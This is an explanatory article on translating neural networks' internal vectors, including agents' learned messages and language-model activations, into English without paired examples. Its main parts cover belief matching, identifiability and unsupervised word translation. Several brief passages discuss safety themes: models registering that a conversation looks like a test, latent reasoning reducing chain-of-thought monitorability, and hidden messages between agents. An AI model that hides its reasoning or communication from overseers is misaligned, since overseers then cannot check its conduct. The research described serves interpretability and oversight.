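# Translating a model's internal code into language without paired examples

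## What it means to translate a code without paired examples

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through many layers of arithmetic. The settings for this arithmetic come from training on data. The network processes every input, whether a photograph, a sentence or a position in a game, as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Researchers have tried for about a decade to translate these vectors into English.

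A translator between two human languages normally learns from paired examples, which are sentences in one language matched with sentences in the other that mean the same thing. Nobody has such pairs for a network's vectors, so attempts to translate them into English rely on other links between the two. The vectors and the English may describe the same situations or come from similar material, or the English may have to contain enough information for a second program to rebuild the vector. These links are the translation's shared grounding. They are sometimes enough to determine the correct translation, but several incompatible translations can also fit them equally well.

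### Activations, embeddings and messages

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. A stack of layers then modifies these vectors, and the model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token, as *Reflections on Neuralese* describes. An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer and one position. An embedding is a vector that a model assigns to a whole item, such as a word, a sentence or an image, usually so that similar items get similar vectors.

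Some networks also send vectors to each other. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) trained pairs of agents, which are programs that observe a game and choose moves in it. At every step, each agent could send the other a message of 64 numbers. Both agents received the same reward, and training adjusted their messages along with their moves. The agents developed a working code without anyone deciding what any number should stand for. Andreas and colleagues named this code "neuralese".

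In one game, two agents drive cars across an intersection and must avoid colliding, though neither can see the other. They might report their exact coordinates at every step, or they might only announce when they enter and leave the intersection. Either strategy would work. An onlooker could easily tell which one the agents use if the messages were in English, but cannot tell from 64 numbers on a screen.

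For language models, much of the interest in translation comes from safety. A model's activations can hold information that never appears in what it writes, such as that the conversation looks like a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate activations into short English descriptions, partly to find such cases before Anthropic releases a model. Older methods express an activation as a weighted sum of entries from a fixed list, either tokens or patterns learned by another network, and someone often still has to work out what the entries mean. English descriptions aren't limited to a fixed list of entries, and anyone can read them.

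Nobody can write paired examples for neuralese, the model's internal code, the way bilingual people write a dictionary, because nobody speaks both languages. People hired to label vectors would already need to know what each vector encodes, which is what the translation is supposed to reveal. Researchers usually have the input that produced an activation, but the network drops some of that input and adds things it has worked out, such as a guess about who the user is. Researchers can also ask a language model what it was representing, but then they depend on the model answering honestly and not drawing new inferences from the full conversation when it answers.

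### The newer sense of "neuralese"

"Neuralese" has since also come to mean reasoning that a model does in vectors instead of writing it out. Current language models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, and reading them back as further input. People who build or supervise these models can read the steps too.

*Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes how continuous thought models work. An ordinary language model uses its hidden state, an activation, to choose a token, which becomes the next input. A continuous thought model uses the hidden state itself as the next input. It produces a sequence of vectors z₁, …, z_L between a marker that opens the reasoning and one that closes it, then answers in words. These vectors have no built-in reading as text.

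*The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, gives efficiency as a main motive for having models reason in vectors instead of text. According to the survey, written reasoning is often redundant and has to proceed one token at a time, whereas a single vector can hold several candidate lines of reasoning at once. An early example was Coconut, released in December 2024. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that its makers compared it with a version of the old model GPT-2 that wrote out its steps. On one logic test, both were right 98.8% of the time, but Coconut used about a tenth as many tokens. On another, Coconut scored 97% and the GPT-2 version scored 77.5%.

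It is less clear how far the models people use in 2026 work like this. Coconut and its successors are research models, which *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes as moving the intermediate reasoning into a small number of continuous states. The best-known case among widely used systems is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, though it is a partial one. Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that part of Astra's architecture uses recurrent depth, in which the vectors pass through the same layers several times before the model produces a token. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gave the only figure it offered, putting the depth of Astra's computation "within a factor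 of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023 (quoted by Hashim, 2026, in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). If that is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concedes that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not mention recurrent depth. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributes the drop in monitorability to the model's greater intelligence rather than to architectural changes.

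Models without loops also do some work between tokens. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any steps. Models such as GPT-5.5 correctly answered half the questions that take people about three minutes, and the task length at which models reach this success rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Redwood has also proposed that companies disclose how much unwritten work their architectures allow, and its *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* turns an idea from Google DeepMind into a way to measure this. Models in 2026 therefore still do most of their long reasoning in text, but they can do work that takes a person a few minutes without writing it out. The old and the new neuralese pose the same problem for a translator because both are learned codes with no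 dictionary.

### What the two sides can share

Suppose a translator can observe the situation in which each message occurs. One log records the agents' messages and another records what human players said in the same game, both with the state of the game at the time. The two logs can come from different matches. The translator can use the first log to work out which states a given message tends to go with, do the same for a given phrase with the second, and then compare the results. Andreas and colleagues translate by belief matching, choosing the phrase that would give a listener beliefs about the speaker's situation most similar to those the message would give.

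Often there is no record of the states, only a collection of messages and a separate collection of text about similar subjects. Translation must then rely on the internal structure of each collection: how often items occur, which ones follow each other, and which lie close together as vectors. Translation between human languages without parallel texts uses the same kind of structure. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, applied this approach to a code that agents had developed while describing photographs to each other, with English image captions as the other collection.

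A reconstruction loop doesn't need text paired with activations. One network receives an activation and writes a description. Another receives only the description and reconstructs the activation, and the training reward depends on how close the reconstruction is to the original. If it is close, the description must have carried most of the information in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who use this loop, acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or its meaning to relate to the activation.

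Methods combine these ingredients. Levy and colleagues also use a loop called back-translation, which translates a text, translates it back, and compares the result with the original. Their loop has real English captions at one end for the output to resemble, which provide much more guidance than reconstruction alone.

### Three symbols and two dictionaries

A toy example shows how far each kind of grounding narrows the possible translations. An automatic weather station sends one symbol a day, K, L or M, and a translator wants to match these with the words "sun", "rain" and "snow". Assume each symbol stands for a different one of these three kinds of weather. There are then six possible dictionaries.

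If reconstruction is the only test, all six translations are perfect. Translating L as "snow" and then "snow" back as L loses nothing. The same is true if L becomes "rain" or even "blick", because the three symbols can be recovered from any wording that keeps them distinct.

Now add two separate collections. The station's log contains K on half the days and L and M on a quarter each. A diary from a town with the same climate has "sun" on half its days, "rain" on a quarter and "snow" on a quarter. Four of the six dictionaries fail, because they match K with a word that is too rare. Two survive:

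| Symbol | Share of the station's log | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1/2 | sun (1/2) | sun (1/2) |
| L | 1/4 | rain (1/4) | snow (1/4) |
| M | 1/4 | snow (1/4) | rain (1/4) |

Both dictionaries fit the data exactly, but one of them is wrong on every wet or snowy day. Another thousand years of the same two logs would not help, because the shares would stay equal. A short log might be worse, because its shares would differ slightly by chance and a program would choose a dictionary based on that difference.

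Statisticians call this a question of identifiability, meaning whether the data determine one answer or fit several equally well. Let t be a dictionary that fits the data, and let s be a way of exchanging English words that leaves every quantity in the data unchanged. Then applying t followed by s gives another dictionary that fits just as well, so the data determine a translation only up to such exchanges. For example, if the data are word frequencies and "rain" and "snow" are equally common, s can swap those two words.

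The translator can tell rain from snow if they differ in the same way in both logs. If rain often comes the day after sun and snow rarely does, the translator can count which of L and M tends to follow K. The same reasoning applies to distances between embeddings. If three points form a triangle with two equal sides, swapping the two points at the ends of the third side leaves every distance unchanged. If all three sides have different lengths, any swap changes at least one distance. Richer structure usually helps, but only if it is asymmetric in the same way in both sets of data.

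Observing the weather shows which dictionary is correct. If the station sent L on a snowy day, and the diarist writes "snow" when it snows, dictionary B is correct, even if the two never recorded the same day. But observation can only distinguish meanings that differ on at least one observed day. If it froze on every snowy day in the logs and on no other, L could just as well mean "freezing". The philosopher W. V. Quine built a general argument about translation on this kind of ambiguity.

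### Degrees of pairing

Researchers disagree about which projects had paired examples. Levy and colleagues describe their work as, to their knowledge, the first attempt to translate a code between agents without parallel data. They count *Translating Neuralese* among the earlier work that depended on parallel pairs, but Andreas and colleagues wrote in that 2017 paper that "we have no parallel data to learn from".

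For Andreas and colleagues, a pair consists of two expressions that serve the same purpose. They argue that an agent's message and a person's phrase from the same state may not be a pair, since the speakers may have chosen to convey different things. An agent at an intersection might send its coordinates where a person would type that they are going first. Their agents and humans played separately, but they had a great deal of English recorded with the state in which it was used: names for colours, descriptions of bird photographs, and more than 2,000 messages from nearly 400 driving games between paid online workers. From this they fitted a model of which phrases people use in which states. They then sampled states and, for each, compared how likely the agent was to send a given message with how likely a person was to use a given phrase.

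Levy and colleagues apply a different standard, counting messages and English as parallel data if they refer to the same states of the same game, because anyone can line them up. They are right that this was possible, since Andreas and colleagues did it themselves for a baseline that they wanted to beat. They ran the agent in states that already had a human label and chose the phrase that most often went with each message, as a conventional translation system would.

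The two teams use the word "parallel" for different things. Neither had paired examples, in the sense of an item of the code matched with a text known to mean the same, but Andreas and colleagues could observe more. In the weather station example, they knew the weather behind every symbol and every word, while the translator of Levy and colleagues had only the two logs. Levy and colleagues had the harder problem, though it is easier than it sounds because of where the second log came from.

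The agents played with photographs from MSCOCO, a public set of about 118,000 training images with five human-written captions each, and the English collection consisted of captions for these images. The program was not given the pairings between captions and messages, but the captions described what the agents had been looking at, and subjects such as giraffes came up as often in the captions as in the game. Someone translating a truly foreign code can't count on such a match. Human categories had also shaped what the agents saw before they exchanged any messages, because their visual network was first trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people sorted into named categories.

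Shared spellings can help a program translate between human languages without paired examples. French and English texts both contain "Paris", "radio" and "1789". A program that uses one vocabulary for both languages treats each of these strings as a single item from the start, which gives it a small ready-made dictionary. Codes made of arbitrary symbols don't provide such a dictionary.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first warm-start their two networks on activations paired with another language model's summaries of the text that produced them. The pairs are loose, because a summary describes the text and not what the activation kept of it. In early experiments without this step, some runs degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving, since reconstruction doesn't require the words to carry their ordinary meanings.

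## Agents' messages translated by the beliefs they produce

A record of the situation behind every message is the richest kind of shared grounding, and Andreas and colleagues gave the first detailed account of how to translate with one. Until then, researchers mostly interpreted agents' messages by grouping the situations that led to similar messages and naming each group by hand. *Translating Neuralese* instead defined a good translation, gave a procedure for finding one, and set a limit on the loss a slightly wrong one can cause.

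### The games and the human data

Each of the two players sees only part of the situation. At every step, a player receives the other's latest message, chooses an action and sends a message back. Both players run the same network, which carries a memory of 256 numbers from one step to the next. Each message consists of 64 numbers rather than words, so the training procedure can calculate how a small change in any of them would have affected the other player's choices, and adjust the sender accordingly.

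Two of the three games are reference games. Both players see the same two colours, or the same two photographs of birds, but only the speaker knows which one is the target, and the listener has to pick it. The third is the driving game, in which each player drives a car around an 8-by-8 grid towards its own goal. A player can drive forward or back, turn left or right, or wait.

The translator can only choose from a fixed list of English phrases. For colours, the list contains every word that appears at least five times in a large collection of colour names. For birds, it contains the 50 most frequent two-word phrases in people's descriptions of the photographs. For driving, it contains every message that appeared more than three times when online workers played the game. The workers could send messages of one to three words.

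### Why the most frequent phrase can be wrong

Andreas and colleagues wanted to improve on a baseline they call the direct method, which picks the phrase that people use most often in the states where the agent sends the message. This method fails when people and agents use messages differently.

In slides for a talk on the paper, Andreas and colleagues use the example of a difficult mathematical formula. When asked about it, a person replies "not sure" and a machine replies "yes". The two replies repeatedly occur together, but neither is a translation of the other.

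An example with invented numbers shows how a message produces a belief. Suppose a driver believes the other car is in the intersection with probability 1/4, approaching it with probability 1/4, and far away with probability 1/2. The other car's agent sends a certain message 80% of the time when it is in the intersection, 20% of the time when it is approaching, and never when it is far away. On receiving the message, the driver multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the message in that state, which gives 0.20, 0.05 and 0. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives the driver's new belief: 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

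The same calculation works for English phrases, with people's habits in place of the agent's:

| Phrase | How often people use it (in intersection / approaching / far away) | Direct score | Resulting belief | Divergence from the agent's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ok" | 50% / 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.886 |
| "coming" | 10% / 30% / 0% | 0.14 | 0.25 / 0.75 / 0 | 0.666 |
| "crossing" | 6% / 2% / 0% | 0.05 | 0.75 / 0.25 / 0 | 0.007 |

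The direct method picks "ok" because people type it half the time wherever they are, but "ok" doesn't change the driver's belief. Although "crossing" is rare, a driver who reads it ends up with nearly the belief that the agent's message would have produced. The rescaling step cancels out the word's rarity, so the belief would be the same if people typed "crossing" ten times as often in both states.

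### The score and how to compute it

In general, let s be the speaker's state and c the listener's context, meaning everything the listener can observe. After a message m, Bayes' rule gives the listener's belief:

p(s | m, c) = p(m | s) p(s | c) / Σ p(m | s′) p(s′ | c)

The sum runs over all states s′ the speaker could be in. To compare the belief P that a message produces with the belief Q that a phrase produces, Andreas and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

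KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(s) ln [P(s) / Q(s)]

The divergence is zero if the two beliefs are identical and infinite if the phrase rules out a state that the message leaves possible. The last column of the table lists these divergences.

The final score q(m, w) for a message m and a phrase w is the divergence averaged over situations, because a message may fit a phrase well in one context and badly in another. Each situation's weight is proportional to p(s, c) p(m | s) p(w | s), which is large if the situation is common and both the message and the phrase are likely in it. The translation of m is the phrase with the lowest score. Translating from English works the same way, with a search over the agents' messages.

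An exact average would require going through every combination of states, so the program estimates it by sampling:

1. Draw a situation at random, which gives a state for the speaker and a context for the listener.
2. Keep the listener's context and draw several other states that the speaker could have been in.
3. Calculate how likely the message is in each of these states, and rescale the results to add up to 1. Do the same for the phrase. This gives two approximate beliefs.
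4. Compute the divergence between them, and average over many situations.

The program repeats this for every phrase on the list.

Translation therefore requires an estimate of how likely a given message is in a given state, for both agents and people. For people, a small network estimates this from the recorded games and descriptions. An agent's message also depends on its memory, so the team trained another small network to predict messages from the current observation alone. The agents' messages are lists of 64 decimals that almost never repeat exactly, so one can't simply count how often each occurs in each state, as one could with discrete symbols. But the team had added random noise to the messages during training, which spreads each one over a range of nearby values. This makes it possible to calculate how likely a vector was in a state that never produced exactly that vector.

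The method doesn't need paired examples, but someone still has to describe the states in a form that both networks can take as input, generate realistic new situations at will, and find out what people say in them. A game's designer can do all of this fairly easily.

### Beliefs or actions

Another way to define a message's meaning is by what it makes the listener do. Andreas and colleagues use an example with three shapes to explain why they rejected this definition.

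A speaker describes a shape, and a listener must pull the lever marked "large" or "small" to match its size. One language has a separate name for each shape, including "hexagon". The other has only two words, "few" and "many", for the number of sides. "Few" applies to one large shape, while "many" applies to the hexagon, which is large, and to a small shape.

Suppose a translator has to put the speaker's message "hexagon" into the second language. If a message's meaning is the action it leads to, the translation is "few". A listener who hears "few" always pulls the "large" lever, which is correct, while one who hears "many" has to guess. But the listener who hears "few" also becomes certain that the shape isn't a hexagon.

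If a message's meaning is the belief it produces, "hexagon" translates to "many". All the probability is on the hexagon after "hexagon" and half of it is after "many", so the divergence is 1 × ln(1 / ½) = ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). After "few", the hexagon has probability zero, so the divergence is infinite.

A translator whose only job is to help people and agents play well together should choose "few". But Andreas and colleagues wanted people to understand what the agents were communicating, and "few" is the worst available word for that. Anyone using translations to supervise a system has the same reason to prefer "many", because a false belief that leads to the right action in one game may lead to a wrong one in another.

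### How much reward a translation can lose

The paper's first proposition bounds how much reward a listener can lose when translations are chosen by belief. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each listener takes the action that is best given its belief. If every message has a translation with a score of at most D, a listener who gets the translations should earn at most √(2D) less on average than one who understands the original messages.

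The proof uses the total variation distance δ between two beliefs, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. The KL divergence between the beliefs is at least 2δ² (Pinsker's inequality), so if the divergence averages at most D, then δ averages at most √(D/2).

Switching from the original belief to the translated one changes the expected reward of any fixed action by at most δ. The action a listener would choose after the original message therefore loses at most δ in expected reward under the translated belief. A listener who hears the translation may choose a different action, but only one whose expected reward is at least as high under the translated belief. Under the original belief, that action's expected reward is lower by at most another δ. The total loss is at most 2δ, which averages at most 2√(D/2) = √(2D).

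With D = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2. For "crossing" in the driving example, where D is 0.007, it is at most 0.12. But the bound weakens quickly as translations get worse. At D = 0.5 it is 1, the entire reward, and for "many" as a translation of "hexagon" it is 1.18. A sharper proof would not help with "many", because a listener who hears it has no reason to prefer either lever, and one who always pulls "small" in that case gets every hexagon wrong.

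The proof also has a gap. It bounds the score D, an average that gives most weight to contexts in which the message and the phrase are both likely. It then uses that bound for the average in the reward calculation, which weights contexts by how often they occur in the game.

This can make a bad translation look safe. Suppose that in half of all games, a driver is on an open road where the other car is always parked. In the other half, the driver is at a junction, and the other car is equally likely to come from the left or the right. An agent driving the other car sends message m when it is parked or coming from the left. People driving that car type "here" every time they are parked, 999 times in 1,000 when they come from the right, and once in 1,000 when they come from the left.

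Translating m as "here" produces exactly the right belief on the open road. At the junction, it makes the driver almost certain that the other car is coming from the right when it is coming from the left. This happens in a quarter of all games, so if a correct belief is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the average loss is 0.25. But m and "here" almost never occur in the same state at the junction, so the junction adds almost nothing to the score. D is about 0.0035, and according to the bound, the loss should be at most 0.083.

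The bound can be repaired by weighting contexts by how often they occur when the speaker sends m. The same steps then prove it, and in this example D rises to 2.3, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee. The published version also holds if what the two players see is statistically independent, because the two sets of weights are then equal. The games in the paper don't meet this condition, since both players see the same pair of colours or birds, or the same road map. Andreas and colleagues present the result as a source of intuition about idealised games, and it still serves that purpose, but it doesn't guarantee how well their translator performs.

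### When people use several strategies

People describe the same situation in different ways. In the driving game, some might give their position on the grid and others their position relative to a landmark. In the colour game, one person might mention how light a colour is and another its hue. An agent may use a strategy that only a few people share.

According to the paper's second proposition, belief matching can find the right translation even when only a minority uses it. Suppose people with different strategies never use the same phrases, and one group's phrases produce exactly the beliefs that the agent's messages produce. Those phrases then score zero and all others score more than zero, so the translator always chooses from them, however small the group is. The direct method would favour the majority's phrases.

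Andreas and colleagues also consider a looser condition, in which strategies may share phrases across states but not within the same state. The translator then recovers a mixture of the human strategies, weighted by context. In practice, it matters more that some people in the data use the agent's strategy often enough for their phrases to be included in the list.

### Results

The main test was a guessing game in which the listener received a translated message and two possible states, and had to say which one the speaker was in. Random guessing is right half the time. The last column of the table gives the same listener's score when the speaker uses the listener's own language.

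| Game and direction | Random phrase | Direct method | Belief matching | Own language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, neuralese to English | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Colours, English to neuralese | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Birds, neuralese to English | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Birds, English to neuralese | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Driving, neuralese to English | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
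| Driving, English to neuralese | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Belief matching outperformed the alternatives in every comparison. Its best results came from translating agents' messages about colours and birds into English. For colours, the listener did slightly better with translated messages than with human ones. Andreas and colleagues conclude that the agents had found a better strategy than the people in the data and that translation preserved it. Part of the explanation may be that the human speakers weren't playing the game and had named colours one at a time, with no second colour to distinguish them from. People had also described the birds one at a time, and this may also be why translation from English gave the agents so little useful information.

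The translations are short lists of words or phrases. For one colour message, the best-scoring words were "magenta", "hot", "rose", "violet" and "purple", and for another they were "olive", "puke", "pea", "grey" and "brown". One bird message was translated as "large bird", "black wings" and "black crown". Andreas and colleagues infer that the agents tell birds apart by coarse attributes such as size and colour. They may be right, but the translations could only come from the 50 most frequent phrases in bird descriptions, which are bound to include few subtle attributes.

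In the driving game, translation into English raised the listener's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.57, about a quarter of the improvement from human messages. The direct method did worse than chance. Driving is harder because a message of a few words leaves many positions possible. Even speakers and listeners who shared a language often failed to identify the state.

A second driving test measured how well agents played with translated messages. The program replayed a real person's moves and messages from a recorded game, while an agent received translations of the messages and drove the other car. The average reward was 1.54 with belief matching, 1.49 with the direct method and 1.35 with random translations, compared with 1.93 for two agents using their own language. Agents completed 67% of games with either belief matching or the direct method and 64% with random translations, so most of the games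 they finished did not depend on understanding the other driver. Because the recorded person could not react to the agent, this test covers only translation from English.

The listener for English in the guessing game was a simple statistical model, not a person. It scored how well a set of words fitted a state, ignoring their order. Andreas and colleagues report that it matched human judgments 83% of the time for colours and 77% for birds and for driving. These figures equal the model's scores on human messages in the last column of the table, so they may only measure how often it picked the state that a human speaker was describing. The model also learned from the same data as the translator. If both learn the same wrong usage of a phrase, the resulting mistranslation will score as a success.

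The translator also always returns the phrase with the lowest score, even if that score is high enough to indicate a poor match. The slides give four candidate translations of a driving message: "I'm done" scores 0.2, "going north" 0.5, "crossing the intersection" 2.3 and "after you" 9.7. The translator picks "I'm done", and would pick "going north" if "I'm done" were missing from the list. If agents told birds apart by a texture that people never mention, the output would still be a phrase about size or colour. Printing the score next to the phrase would partly remedy this, because readers could then see when the best candidate was a poor one.

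### From game-playing agents to language models

Andreas and Klein soon extended the approach in *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (2017), where a network maps each message to the objects it applies to in a scene. A message's meaning is then the pattern of objects it picks out across many scenes (its truth conditions), and one can compare this with the pattern for a human phrase.

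Later work relaxed the need to observe states. Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, consider an observer who sees the messages and the listener's moves but not what the speaker saw. The speaker knows where the goal is on a small grid, and the listener has to walk there. If the listener moves right twice and then up, and players waste no steps, the goal must be in one of the two rightmost columns and cannot be in the bottom row. Each further game with the same message rules out more squares.

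Cope and McBurney trained a network to make this kind of inference on a 5-by-5 grid. It identified 12 of the 25 goals correctly, placed another 12 one step away from the right square, and placed the last one two steps away. The result is encouraging, but the test was favourable because the network used the same policy that had produced the listener's moves. The paper also explains why actions can leave a message's meaning ambiguous. A speaker who says "go up" and one who names the goal square can lead the listener along the same path.

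The agents that exchange vectors in 2026 are mostly language models. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe Interlat, a system in which one model writes a plan for a task and sends another model the activation vectors from writing it instead of the text. In simulated household tasks of a kind seen in training, a receiving model based on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 70.5% of the time with the vectors, 64.3% with the written plan and 62.1% with no message.

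Interlat's training relies on the definition of meaning that Andreas and colleagues rejected. Part of the objective trains the receiver to respond to the vectors as it would to the written plan, by reducing the KL divergence between its output probabilities in the two cases. Belief matching also uses KL divergence, but to compare what the receiver could conclude about the sender rather than what the receiver does. As the shapes example shows, two messages can produce the same behavior without having the same meaning, so the written plan is only a rough guide to the content of the vectors. When Du and colleagues train a sender to compress its message to as few as eight vectors, those vectors no longer have a corresponding text.

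Several projects in 2026 tested whether the receiver uses the content of such messages, usually by swapping messages between examples. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), a small model answered 72.9% of questions correctly with the right message, 8.6% with none and 9.3% with a message from a different example. When the experimenters changed the fact given to the sender, the receiver switched to the matching answer in 72.9% of cases. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) applies a similar swap to the stored intermediate results that some systems pass between models, and *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) adapts measures developed for game-playing agents.

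Swapping provides strong evidence that a message carries a particular fact, but only if someone already suspects the fact and can change it. Probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a property in a vector, also require someone to choose the property in advance, so neither method can describe in English something nobody thought to look for. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* used probes on a system of four agents and identified the task and each agent's role almost perfectly. It also found information about whether the answer was correct, but found just as much in a model working alone, so that information did not come from the agents' communication.

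Other research on these vectors avoids English. Yang and Eshraghian (2025), in *Direct Semantic Communication Between Large Language Models via Vector Translation*, trained a translator between the vectors of two models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* proves that, under certain assumptions, the hidden variables behind two agents' states are identifiable, including which ones the agents share, but someone must still work out what to call each variable. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to describe their observations in human language from the start, and found that these agents outperformed agents that had invented their own code. This approach removes the need for a translator but doesn't help anyone interpret an existing code. *Beyond tokens*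 (2026), a survey, reports that designers have settled on a compromise, using natural language where people need to check the work and vectors for signals between agents.

Nobody appears to have used belief matching to translate the vectors that language models exchange into English, probably because its requirements are hard to meet for these models. In the driving game, a state is a position, a direction, a goal and a map. A language model's state is all of its input so far, and there is no record of what people would say in each state. Current language models could perhaps estimate how likely a person is to write a given phrase in a given context, which would replace the 382 games between paid workers, but researchers would still have to decide which differences between contexts matter.

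Andreas and colleagues foresaw a wider use for their method. They pointed out that any network with an encoder, which turns an input into a vector, and a decoder, which uses the vector, is playing a communication game with itself, and that one could translate the beliefs its vectors produce. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a similar aim, but they produce text from which a network can rebuild the vector. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) extends this approach to several other models by routing their activations into an existing autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B without retraining it. A classifier trained on the autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's own activations was 95.3% accurate on those descriptions and 84.9% to 94.4% accurate on descriptions of the other models' activations. The same method could in principle work for vectors that agents send each other.

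The guessing game has stayed in use longer than the translation method. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives a reader an English description of an activation and several accounts of the conversation it came from, and asks which account is true. Readers did well when the false accounts described other conversations, but barely beat the baseline when the false accounts were versions of the true one with one or two details changed. The 2017 scores came from choices between two states, so they also depend on how different those states were.

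## Human languages translated from unpaired text

Belief matching requires a record of the situation behind every message. Codebreakers have long worked without one, using only what they know about the language of the hidden message. Machine translation researchers applied the same idea to translating between human languages, and several later attempts to translate networks' codes use their methods and rely on the same assumptions.

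### Decipherment

A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, always in the same way. The key is the list of 26 replacements. A codebreaker who knows the message is in English can look for a key that turns it into probable English, without seeing a coded message next to its solution.

In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how long a message must be for this to give a single answer. There are 26! ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ keys, so specifying one takes log₂ 26! ≈ 88 bits. If all letters were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. English letters carry only about 1.5 bits each, because the surrounding letters make them predictable. For example, "u" nearly always follows "q". The difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy of English.

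A wrong key turns the message into a more or less random string of letters. There are about 2^(4.7N) strings of N letters, and about 2^(1.5N) of them are plausible English, so a wrong key produces plausible English with a probability of about 2^(−3.2N). The expected number of wrong keys that do so is therefore

2^88 × 2^(−3.2N) = 2^(88 − 3.2N)

This number falls to 1 when N = 88 / 3.2, or roughly 28 letters. At 20 letters, millions of wrong keys still give plausible English. At 40 letters, the chance that any wrong key does is about one in a trillion.

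The calculation is idealised. A message of 28 letters won't contain the whole alphabet, so it can't determine the replacements for the missing letters, but these aren't needed to read it. The calculation also doesn't provide a way to find the right key among the 4 × 10²⁶ possible ones. A program can do this by starting with a guess based on letter frequencies, swapping two letters at a time, and keeping the swaps that make the output more probable as English.

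If every string of letters were equally likely, the redundancy would be zero and no message would be long enough to decipher. The same problem arose with rain and snow in the weather station example, because they were equally common in both logs.

Ravi and Knight applied this idea to translation in 2011. They treated a foreign text as if it were English in cipher and looked for the key that made the output probable English. A one-to-one dictionary of 10,000 words has about 118,000 bits of freedom, so by the same rough formula, a text of 20,000 to 24,000 words should be enough to determine it if each word has 5 or 6 bits of redundancy. But in real translation, many words have several translations, and their order changes. Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, note that the decipherment method only handled rather short sentences,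 and only in very simple settings or between closely related languages.

### Aligning word vectors

The next methods represented each word as a vector, called an embedding. A program can compute embeddings from a large amount of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that these vectors form similar patterns in different languages. If "cat" is close to "dog" and far from "parliament" in English, the same tends to be true of the Italian words. Mikolov's team used a dictionary of 5,000 words to find a linear map from one language's vectors to another's, and could then translate words that weren't in the dictionary.

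In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) mapped one language's word vectors onto another's without a dictionary. They started with vectors trained separately on each language's Wikipedia, with 300 numbers for each of the language's 200,000 most frequent words. Their program finds the map, a matrix W, in two stages.

The first stage is adversarial matching. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish English vectors mapped by W from real Italian ones. At the same time, training adjusts W to make the discriminator misclassify them. If the discriminator can no longer do better than chance, the two clouds of vectors have the same shape and position. This stage uses only the 50,000 most frequent words, because rare words have less reliable vectors.

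Conneau and colleagues also keep W close to an orthogonal map, which can rotate or reflect the cloud but can't stretch it. After each training step, they apply the correction

W ← (1 + β)W − β(WWᵀ)W, with β = 0.01

If W were a single number w, this would replace w with 1.01w − 0.01w³, which moves it towards 1 or −1. For a matrix, it pulls the stretching factor in every direction towards 1. An orthogonal map leaves all distances within the English cloud unchanged, so it preserves the information about English in the vectors.

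The second stage, refinement, makes the rough alignment more precise. The program finds pairs of frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours after mapping, and treats these pairs as a dictionary. It then finds the orthogonal matrix W that minimises ‖WX − Y‖, where the columns of X are the vectors of the source words and the columns of Y are the vectors of their supposed translations. This is known as the Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution.

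Expanding the square gives

‖WX − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(WXYᵀ)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on W, so the best W makes tr(WXYᵀ) as large as possible. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, which here is YXᵀ = UΣVᵀ, with U and V orthogonal and Σ diagonal with no negative entries. Substituting it turns the trace into tr(ΣUᵀWV). The matrix UᵀWV is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when this matrix is the identity. Therefore

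W = UVᵀ

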